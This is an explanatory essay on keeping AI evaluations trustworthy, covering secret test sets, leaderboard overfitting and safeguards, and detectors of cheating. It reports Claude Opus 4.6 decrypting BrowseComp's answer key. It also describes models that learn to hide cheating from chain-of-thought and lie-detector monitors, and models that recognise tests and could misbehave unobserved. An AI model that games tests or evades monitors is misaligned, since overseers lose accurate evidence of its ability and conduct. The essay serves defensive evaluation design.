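Truong and colleagues compare this randomness to changing the questions in a hidden test, which may give the same model different scores on two occasions. The variation is small if the test is long. For a model that answers 70 percent correctly, drawing 1,000 new questions typically shifts the score by about 1.5 points, compared with about 6 points for 60 questions. A long hidden test therefore protects mainly by keeping the answers from developers, and only slightly by making scores vary at random. Braverman and Garg themselves considered secrecy impractical because some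 information always leaks.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied tests in which people know what the tester measures but not how much each measure counts. The tester announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. This can beat every transparent scheme if the people taking the test dislike risk and know better than the tester which measure is easier for them to raise.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 hours, each of which can add 2 points to measure A or 1 point to measure B. If both measures count equally, the developer spends every hour on A. If a coin toss after the work is done decides which one counts, a developer who cares only about the average result still spends every hour on A. But if the value of a result grows with its square root, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before, the developer spends 67 hours on A and 33 on B. The scores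 are then 133 on A and 33 on B, instead of 200 and 0. An evaluator who knew that A was easier could have announced a higher weight for B instead.

AI developers may not dislike risk in this way. A company with one flagship model probably does, while a start-up that profits only from first place may prefer to gamble. Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward regardless of risk, so random weights have the same effect on it as publishing their average. Hidden weights may therefore restrain a cautious company but not its training process.

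An evaluator can also leave a rule undecided. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) showed that when some aspects of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other aspects out of the contract. An evaluator might say that there will be a pass mark for safety but that nobody has set it yet. Developers can't guess the mark because it doesn't exist yet, but they may reasonably fear that the evaluator will pick one to suit itself.

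Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that a hidden rule can be less accurate than a published one, particularly when the tester doesn't know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) showed that when people pool their results within groups, some groups can learn more about a hidden rule than others and are therefore better able to improve. In AI, a large company that has submitted fifty models will know far more about a private test than a university group submitting its first.

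### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, to prevent gaming, and publishing its design, so that outsiders can judge it. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules that turn outputs into a final score. The design is the explanation of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does. They compare five existing tests with this ideal.

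| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission exam | Secret, under supervised conditions | Specifications and validation studies published | Relies on test takers forgetting the questions |
| NIST's face recognition test | Secret, often even afterwards | Protocols and detailed results published | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL rankings | Secret | Broad description published | The company also sells training data |
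| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, but a public scoring formula | Published, with much of the data | Companies can choose which results to show |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost all public | Fully published | Models can memorise it |

The SAT comes closest to the ideal. The College Board, which runs it, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades, including for different groups of students, so a university can judge the exam without seeing future questions. Keeping questions secret is harder for AI evaluations. A pupil remembers only a few questions after the exam, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, where the company could keep them.

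NIST avoids this by having companies hand over their face recognition software, which it runs on its own images. It also reports errors in detail, including differences between demographic groups. As a government institute, it sells nothing to the companies it ranks.

Chatbot Arena shows why secret questions are not enough. Users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a chess rating formula turns the votes into ratings. Nobody can memorise prompts that users have yet to write. But Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good, and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the top-rated one would on average have scored about 20 points above its true rating. An evaluator can prevent this by agreeing before the test to publish every result.

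The least convincing part of Truong and colleagues' proposal is keeping the scoring rules secret along with the questions. Developers do tune their models to known rules. But secrecy makes scoring mistakes like those in GraphWalks harder for outsiders to catch, and it lets the evaluator change the rules after seeing the results. A better compromise is to fix the rules beforehand and publish them with the scores.

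### Who checks a secret test?

Supporters of full transparency argue that hiding any part of a test can conceal bias and gives an advantage to people with inside access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Others think an accurate score matters more than reproducibility, and would keep nearly everything secret because models can memorise anything public. Both sides have a point, and the objections to secrecy are hard to dismiss when the evaluator has other business with the companies it tests.

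Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models in SEAL. Even if nobody leaks a question, the tasks it writes for a client may resemble those in its private test, because similar experts write both. This would give the client an advantage that outsiders can't measure without seeing both sets of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, faced similar criticism in January 2025 over its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, because it had been slow to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems.

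Even if every evaluator were impartial, researchers still couldn't repeat a private test, look at the questions a model got wrong or check whether the answer key is right. If two private rankings disagree, readers can't find out why. Scale AI publishes its methods and has planned outside reviews, but describing a method provides weaker evidence than letting researchers repeat the test.

Three measures would meet much of this criticism without releasing the questions.

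The evaluator can publish a fingerprint of the test before using it. A standard program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. When the evaluator releases the questions, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that they haven't changed. The file should also include the answers, the scoring formula and a long random number, so that nobody can use the fingerprint to confirm a guess at the file's contents. A fingerprint can't show that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them.

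An outside auditor can hold a copy in escrow, under agreed limits on what the auditor may do with it and reveal about it. The auditor can check a random sample of the answers and rerun a few models. As with known fakes, a sample of 60 is usually enough to find an error if 5 percent of the answers are wrong. The auditor should have no business ties to the developers on the list, and its contract should let it publish criticism without the evaluator's approval.

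Finally, the evaluator can release questions when it retires them. Researchers can then study old errors, and developers who suspected unfair treatment can check for it.

### How ARC Prize divides its tasks

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, keeps some tasks in a test more secret than others. Its ARC-AGI tests measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

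ARC Prize published 1,000 tasks for training and another 120 for practice evaluation. It uses a semi-private set of 120 tasks to test commercial models over the internet. It calls this set semi-private because the companies that run those models receive the tasks and could in principle keep them. A private set of 120 tasks is for a public contest, in which entries run without internet access on machines that the contestants don't control. No outside company receives the private tasks, so ARC Prize can't use them to test a model that exists only on its developer's computers.

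ARC Prize tested the tasks on people and aimed to make the three evaluation sets equally difficult. A model that does much better on the public set than on the semi-private one has probably seen or tuned to the public tasks. But with 120 tasks in each set, a gap of up to 13 percentage points could easily be chance for a model that solves about half of them. To detect a gap of 5 points, an evaluator would need about 770 tasks in each set.

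Comparing public and semi-private scores also wouldn't reveal a leak of the semi-private tasks, because a model trained on both sets would show no gap. ARC Prize could check for a leak by comparing semi-private and private scores, but only for models that developers were willing to hand over.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 found BrowseComp's answers

BrowseComp, OpenAI's web-search benchmark, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. OpenAI published the test but encrypted the answers. Encryption keeps readable answers off the web, where they could end up in training data. But the key was in BrowseComp's public source code, so anyone who wanted to read the answers could decrypt them.

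In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on two of the questions. One copy of the model planned the search and handed tasks to other copies, which could search the web, open pages and run programs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* recounts what happened.

The model began by searching for the answer legitimately. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text) in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it reasoned in writing that such an oddly specific question might come from an exam or an AI benchmark. It considered whether the question had no answer and was meant to test whether a model would admit that it couldn't find one. It then worked through known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp.

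Next it found the encryption method and the key in the public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. The first copy of the file was in a format its web tool couldn't read, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. It decrypted all 1,266 answers. It confirmed the answer to one question with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and submitted the answer to the other directly.

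The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed because files were unreadable or sites required a login. In four cases, it stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer. Attempts were therefore nine times as common as successes, and technical accidents accounted for much of the difference.

Anthropic did not regard this as a failure of alignment, since nobody had told the model to limit its search. That is a fair judgement of the model's conduct, but the two answers were still fakes for anyone reading the score, because each was meant to show that the model could find an obscure fact on the web, and the model had found an answer key instead.

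The effect on the score was small. An improved detection program flagged 11 solutions from the team set-up in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the pages with leaked answers and ran those 11 questions again, and the model got 8 of them right. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. For the best set-up with a single copy of the model, the program flagged 3 more solutions. Anthropic marked these wrong without running them again, which lowered that score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. (The Decoder's rates of 0.87 and 0.24 percent for the two set-ups match these 11 and 3 solutions, not the 18 attempts to find the answer key.)

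The two corrections follow different rules. If Anthropic had marked all 11 team solutions wrong, that score would have been 85.94 percent. Readers can calculate this because Anthropic published how many solutions were flagged and how it handled them, which is a good reason for every evaluator to do the same.

Blocking websites is a weak defence for a test like this, because the model needs the web and new copies of the answers can appear anywhere. Evaluators also have to decide whether to publish the list of blocked sites. Anthropic published its full list for another test, Humanity's Last Exam, which helps other evaluators repeat the test but also shows anyone seeking leaked answers where to look. It would be safer to publish some sample questions and keep the remaining answers on a server that only the grader can reach.

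### What to publish, escrow, delay or withhold

The table applies these lessons to the parts of an evaluation. It is meant for tests important enough that someone might try to fake the results. For a small research benchmark, publishing everything and replacing it often may take less work than keeping parts of it secret.

| Part of the evaluation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures, what it leaves out, and the evidence that it works | Publish before use | Readers can't interpret a score without it |
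| Who paid for the test and who has seen the questions | Publish before use, and update | Readers can allow for conflicts of interest |
| Sample questions | Publish, and never count them in the score | Outsiders can judge the style and find ambiguities |
| Grading program, without the answers | Publish after attacking and repairing it | Outsiders can find errors, and a sound grader doesn't depend on secrecy |
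| Fingerprint of the questions, answers and scoring formula | Publish before the first run | The evaluator can't change the test unnoticed |
| Scoring formula and pass mark | Delay until the results appear | Developers can't tune to them, and the fingerprint fixes them in advance |
| Settings, number of attempts and treatment of suspected cheating | Publish with every score | Readers can recalculate the score under a different rule |
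| Live questions and answers | Withhold from developers and the web, with a copy in escrow | An auditor can check them without exposing them |
| Full transcripts | Escrow while the questions are live, then publish | They show how the model got its score, but they contain the questions |
| Retired questions | Delay, then publish | Researchers can check past results |
| Methods of detecting cheating | Publish that they exist, withhold the details, and let an auditor test them | Developers can't train models to evade details they don't know |
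| Questions that would help someone build a weapon | Withhold permanently, with a copy in escrow at a suitable government body | The content is dangerous even after the test has retired |

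## Limiting what each use of the test gives away

A secret test becomes less reliable with use, because the developer learns something about the questions from every score the evaluator returns. After collecting enough scores, a developer can get a higher one without improving the model. Central banks have a similar problem with counterfeit detectors, because a counterfeiter can buy one and test forgeries on it.

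### Detectors on open sale

A counterfeiter who owns the same detector as a shop can test fakes on it until one passes. Central banks can't prevent this, but they can limit how much it helps. Most importantly, the detectors on sale don't check for the secret compounds that central banks' own sorting machines detect, so a fake that passes every shop's detector can still fail at the central bank.

The ECB's *Testing of banknote authentication devices* describes how euro-area central banks test these devices free of charge for manufacturers who ask. The tests cover only devices that give a plain verdict through a light, a sound or a short text. This rule sets the scope of the testing, but it also limits what counterfeiters can learn by practising on a device, since a plain verdict reveals less than a list of the features that failed.

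To pass, a device must catch every fake in a test deck that includes counterfeits found in circulation and imitations that the central banks made themselves. It must also accept at least 90 percent of the genuine notes, of which there are 20 for each denomination and series. The ECB publishes a list of the devices that pass and says nothing about those that fail. A counterfeiter therefore can't use the list to find out which detectors miss some fakes, but a shopkeeper can't tell a device that failed from one that nobody tested.

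A listing lapses after 12 months unless the device passes again, because the banks keep adding new counterfeits to the deck. The ECB's *List of successfully tested banknote authentication devices* (2026) identifies each device by its hardware and software versions, so a pass applies only to those versions. AI evaluators should also tie each result to a specific version of a model, since developers often update a model without changing its name.

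### What selection alone adds

Practice against an AI test can be as simple as submitting several models and reporting the best score. Suppose a test has 400 questions and a model's true accuracy is 50 percent. Luck with the questions typically shifts its score by

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

If a developer has k equally good models and reports only the best result, the expected score is

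50 + 2.5 × m,

where m is the average size of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 models m is about 2.0, so the developer can expect to report 55 percent. No model is better than the others, and the winner would average 50 percent on new questions.

This gain grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so even picking the best of 1,000 would add only about 8 points. Lengthening the test to 1,600 questions would halve the gain. The gain is also smaller for versions of one model, because they tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 27 gains 2.5 points instead of 5.

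### When each submission builds on the last

Developers can do much better if they use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. For a test of yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50 percent.
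3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these slight advantages. The table gives approximate results for the 400-question test.

| Submissions (k) | Reporting the best one | Combining them by majority |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 55% | 56% |
| 100 | 56% | 61% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% |
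| 1,000 | 58% | 81% |

The error from selection grows as √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, while the error from this attack grows as √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the selection error by about 1.4 and the attack error by 10.

Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limits how often people may submit and rounds the scores slightly, but rounding has to be coarse to help. Blum and Hardt's proof covers any rounding finer than 1/√n for a test of n questions. With 400 questions, that is 5 percentage points, so reporting whole percentages would not stop the attack. Real developers submit models instead of random answers, but a team does something similar when it keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it.

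Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple limit on the damage. Suppose a model without the required ability would pass a fresh test with probability β. If the answers returned so far amount to k bits of information, that probability can rise to at most

2ᵏ × β.

If the pass mark on a 400-question test is about 62 percent, a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent passes once in a million attempts. After ten pass-or-fail results, its chance of passing is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in a million, which is about 0.1 percent. An exact score can take 401 values, so after two exact scores the limit is 401², or about 160,000, in a million, which is 16 percent.

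Answers that are nearly always the same reveal even less. If a developer submits 100 times and passes at most twice, there are only 5,051 possible sequences of results, and the limit is about 0.5 percent. A test that almost everyone fails, or an alarm that almost never sounds, can therefore be used many more times than a test that returns a number. These limits hold however cleverly the developer uses the answers, provided the developer learns nothing else.

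### Two ways to reuse a test safely

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that lets people check their work against a held-out set many times. It needs a practice set of the same kind, which the developer can see. For each model:

1. The procedure computes the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, it returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the practice score was about right.
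3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In one experiment, the data had 10,000 features unrelated to the correct answer, so no method could truly beat 50 percent accuracy. An analyst used 10,000 held-out examples to help choose 500 features, then tested the result on the same examples and got a reported accuracy of over 63 percent. With Thresholdout, the estimate stayed close to the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried some real information, and the analyst could still find a good method with Thresholdout.

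The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them count against the budget. But for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and the looser ones they chose for their experiment worked.

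Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no practice set. It compares each submission with the same team's best score so far. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points and a published score of 60, a submission that scores 61.5 gets back 60, and one that scores 62.7 gets back 62. The team can't learn from small fluctuations because the Ladder never shows them.

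Up to a constant factor, the Ladder's largest error after k submissions is

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

and no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n). This is far better than an ordinary leaderboard when k is large, but it again promises little for a small test. With 400 questions, 100 submissions and a step of 5 points, the proof only limits the error to about 55 points. With 100,000 questions the limit is 8 points.

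The Ladder does much better in practice than these worst cases. Blum and Hardt ran their majority attack on a test with 4,000 answers, comparing an ordinary leaderboard with a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the Ladder publishes few scores for the attacker to use. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings barely changed, which suggests that honest competitors would lose little if evaluators adopted it.

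### Why language models break the guarantees

The assumption that causes the most trouble is that only the score leaks. Competitors in a Kaggle contest can see the test cases but not the answers. This is safe when nobody can work out the answers with certainty from the test cases, as with people's ratings of a photograph. But an expert or a stronger model can work out the answers to most questions for language models. Limiting the number of scores does not stop a developer that runs the model on its own servers from logging all 400 questions in one run, having somebody answer them, and training on the result.

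Both procedures also assume that the questions are independent random samples from whatever the test is meant to represent. Benchmark authors usually pick questions by hand, and several may come from one source. If 400 questions fall into 40 groups of ten closely related questions, they may give little more information than 40 independent questions.

Evaluators who use the Ladder also have to know who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, so if a company has ten accounts, the test must be ten times as long. AI developers don't need false accounts, because subsidiaries, business partners and customers who fine-tune the model can all submit versions and share what they learn.

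### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, shows how much this matters in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Researchers found that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on the main leaderboard and had 16 versions on the one for images. Google had 10 private versions, and they found none from academic laboratories.

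They then tried it themselves by entering one model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so a 17-point gap is normal chance variation, but a company that could withdraw the lower rating would be left with the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

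Private testing also gives companies data, because they can record the prompts that their models receive. When the Cohere team tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 30 percent. In their training experiments, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks.

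The Arena's operators disputed much of this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that any provider could test private versions, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts judged by a model, is not the Arena. They also rejected a simulation in which private testing added as many as 100 points. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says this result depends entirely on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated versions vary. In the operators' own simulation, based on real Arena data, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes added about 11 points.

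The operators seem to be right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues report its result as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a typical error of about 5 points per rating, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 10 points. That is half the gain in the earlier example, which assumed an error of 10 points. New votes after release also remove this luck over time.

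But fresh votes don't address the rest of the criticism. If the versions differ in how much voters like them, a company can use private testing to find the one they like best, and that version will keep winning votes whether or not it is more useful. The operators regard this as the benchmark working as intended. Yet before the paper appeared, they criticised Meta for not making clear that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After it appeared, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the operators' first reply had ignored the problem of companies quietly dropping their weaker results.

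Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and allowing perhaps three private versions at a time. The rules LMArena adopted in May 2025 only partly follow this advice. If a provider tests more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. A provider that tests exactly ten avoids the label and can still gain 7 or 8 points by luck. Providers also still receive private ratings and up to 20 percent of the votes on their unreleased models.

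### Training against a detector

A developer who submits 27 versions of a model gets 27 scores, but reinforcement learning may use millions of scores. If those scores come from the evaluation itself, or from a detector the evaluator relies on, the model gets far more practice than any counterfeiter gets with a shop's detector.

Much of the research on this concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Another model can monitor this reasoning and flag signs of cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) discusses work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model when its reasoning is flagged can remove the visible signs of cheating but leave the misbehaviour in place. The monitor then flags fewer problems, and the developer loses its best way of finding them.

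Later experiments show that this outcome is not inevitable. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models on programming tasks where cheating arises naturally, and penalised them when a detector reading their activations signalled deception. Some models learned to evade the detector, but others became honest, which could happen when the penalty was large enough and training kept the model close to its starting point. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports similar conditions for training with lie detectors. The detector must catch most lies, the model must stay close to its original behaviour, and it should learn from examples collected beforehand instead of from its own new attempts. The last condition probably helps because a model that makes no new attempts is less likely to stumble on a lie that the detector misses.

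*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy) reports that training with a lie detector produces either an honest model or one that gives deceptive responses 80 percent of the time, depending largely on the detector's accuracy.

Whether training rewards deception depends on how often the detector catches it. Suppose a deceptive answer earns 1 point if the detector misses it and 0 if caught, while an honest attempt earns half a point on average. Deception then scores higher on average unless the detector catches at least half of it. If a caught answer loses a point instead of scoring 0, the detector needs to catch only a quarter. But the average catch rate can be misleading, because training will favour whichever kind of deception the detector misses most often.

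A different approach is to reward reasoning for being informative, without penalising any particular content. Let X be the task, Z the written reasoning, O the model's output, and Y the thing a monitor looks for, such as whether the model cheated. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses the identity

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Here I(A; B | C) measures how much knowing B reduces our uncertainty about A when we already know C. The left side measures how much information the reasoning gives about the output, and training can reward it without labelled examples of cheating. Monitoring depends on the first term on the right. Training could raise only the other term, so the method isn't guaranteed to help the monitor unless training adds relevant information to the reasoning without removing any.

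*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested whether this kind of training can repair a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. At first, the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the model's cheating. After extra training that rewarded informative reasoning, it caught 54.5 percent, but it also raised false alarms on 20.1 percent of honest attempts. A more cautious version of the training, which limited how far the model could change, made the monitor more useful and raised the share of tasks the model really solved from 11.2 to 48.6 percent. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one small model and knew about its fault because they had created it, whereas a developer who doesn't know that a monitor has stopped working has no reason to repair it.

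### Which detectors to keep out of training

There is a good case for training on some detectors. Ordinary training can reward deception, as Cundy points out about training on users' approval. If a developer leaves out a detector that would catch some of this deception, training reinforces it. Detectors can also provide feedback where human judgement is too slow or expensive. For example, *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations to find invented facts in its answers and grade its corrections, then trains the model on the results.

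A detector used to train a model no longer provides independent evidence about that model. If it stops raising alarms, the developer can't tell from the detector alone whether the model improved or learned to evade it. The developer therefore has to keep at least one good detector out of training, just as central banks keep their secret sensors out of the detectors sold to shops.

Developers will still act on what that detector finds, which also makes it less reliable, but much more slowly than training against it would. A developer who uses it once to choose among ten finished models gets at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information from it, so by the 2ᵏ limit a false pass becomes at most ten times as likely. A training run that uses its yes-or-no result on each of a million attempts could get a million bits, which makes the limit too high to rule anything out.

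When the held-out detector raises an alarm, the developer should look for the cause, such as a training task with a loophole, and fix that. Retraining the model until the alarm stops would turn the detector into a training signal. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations, which can stop a probe-based detector from working even if nobody penalises the model for triggering it. The evaluator should therefore recheck the detector on known examples of deception after each major round of training.

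### What developers say they do

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it does not train on the model's chain of thought. It also says it did not train this model on staged scenarios like those in its misbehaviour tests, partly because such training may help a model recognise tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that changes in training may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which at least avoids depending on one signal.

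AI developers have unintentionally given graders access to models' chains of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in some of OpenAI's training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes.

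OpenAI investigated and found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how well monitors could read the models. Redwood largely accepted this, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But the measurements could not rule out small effects. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those, it would have marked down about 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

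OpenAI found the problem with a system that scans training runs for this mistake, and every developer that relies on a held-out signal needs a similar system. Anthropic had less at stake because its published risk report doesn't rely much on reading the chain of thought, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* acknowledges.

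Mistakes also happen with ordinary test questions. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. It later issued a correction saying that the training data had also included the public test tasks. It replaced the public scores in its chart with results from the semi-private set, on which it had not trained. Anthropic could still report a usable score only because ARC Prize had kept a separate set of tasks.

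### A usage budget

Before the first run, an evaluator can turn all this into a written budget that sets who may use each part of the test, how often, and what they get back. The numbers below are a starting point for a test with 400 questions per run.

| Part of the test | Who may use it | How often | What comes back | When it retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | Anyone | Without limit | Full results for each question | Never, but they don't count towards the score |
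| Development questions | Registered developers | Three versions per release | Best score so far, in steps of 5 points | When any developer has used its three runs |
| Final questions | The evaluator | One run per company | Exact score, published whatever it is | At the end of that round of testing |
| Held-out detector | A team that doesn't train the model | Once per finished model | Pass, or a request to investigate | When anyone trains on it, or it misses known examples |

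Scores need to be imprecise only for questions that will be reused. The evaluator can report exact scores on the final questions because it retires them straight afterwards, and it can then publish the questions. Every company should do its final run at about the same time, before the questions can spread.

The evaluator should count runs by company, including subsidiaries and partners. It should also count runs that crashed or that the developer withdrew, because the developer's servers still received the questions. If the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, as NIST does with face recognition software, the questions don't leak and the development set can last longer.

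The budget also determines how many questions to write. A bank of 2,000 final questions is enough for five rounds of 400. If each question costs $200 to write and check, each round uses up $80,000 worth of questions. Developers who want extra runs could pay for the questions they use up, with a discount or a free allowance for university groups. The price should otherwise be the same for everyone, and the money should go towards new questions, so that the evaluator has no reason to favour its best customers.

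## Making the test look like ordinary use

A usage budget protects the questions, but a model that has never seen them may still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Central banks don't need to disguise their sorting machines, because a banknote has the same ink and paper in the machine as in a till.

Car regulators have faced this problem before. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen cars changed how their engines ran during laboratory emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. More precise laboratory instruments would not have helped, because the readings were correct for a car in a laboratory but were wrongly treated as evidence of its emissions on the road.

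A model could acquire such a switch without anyone intending it, whereas a car needs a programmer to write one. If training penalises bad behaviour only where the developer looks, it can produce a model that behaves well only there. *The Argument*, an online analysis of the limits of AI evaluation, compares this to weeds that evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't.

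### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from ordinary use. Its 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, include both chats and longer sessions in which a model used tools. Each of the 12 models judged a transcript by answering up to five questions, such as whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

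The researchers summarised each judge's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal).

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. In each of the three commercial families the newest model did best, so models released since then probably do better.

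If scores follow normal curves, AUROC can be converted to d′, the measure used in the banknote experiments. An AUROC of 0.76 is a d′ of about 1.0, and 0.89 is about 1.7. Members of the public scored about 1.8 when they could see and feel a banknote for a second. So Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests roughly as well as ordinary people recognise fake notes when asked to look for them.

That is far from perfect, but a model could still misbehave unobserved by waiting for clear cases. Suppose it acts only when it is confident enough to mistake just 1 test in 100 for ordinary use. On the same assumption, it would reach that confidence in about 28 percent of ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.89, and in about 9 percent with an AUROC of 0.76.

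The judges also mistook some ordinary transcripts for tests. Six of the models gave ordinary transcripts an average score of about 0.5, so a single answer of "this is a test" means little. AUROC is useful here because it depends only on how a judge ranks the transcripts, so a judge can't improve its result by giving every transcript the same high score.

Li and colleagues found two biases in earlier methods:

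- An earlier benchmark chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. This understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues instead choose the best questions for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts.
- Earlier studies mixed ordinary transcripts written by different models. Every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. The identity of the writer explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when it should explain none, and it could change which judge appeared most aware.

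Even the corrected figures measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, so they probably overstate how often it recognizes one unprompted. They could also understate this ability, because a model might hide it by answering wrongly. Li and colleagues know of no study that has tested for this.

### Several abilities under one name

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 did better than chance at telling tests from ordinary use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07.

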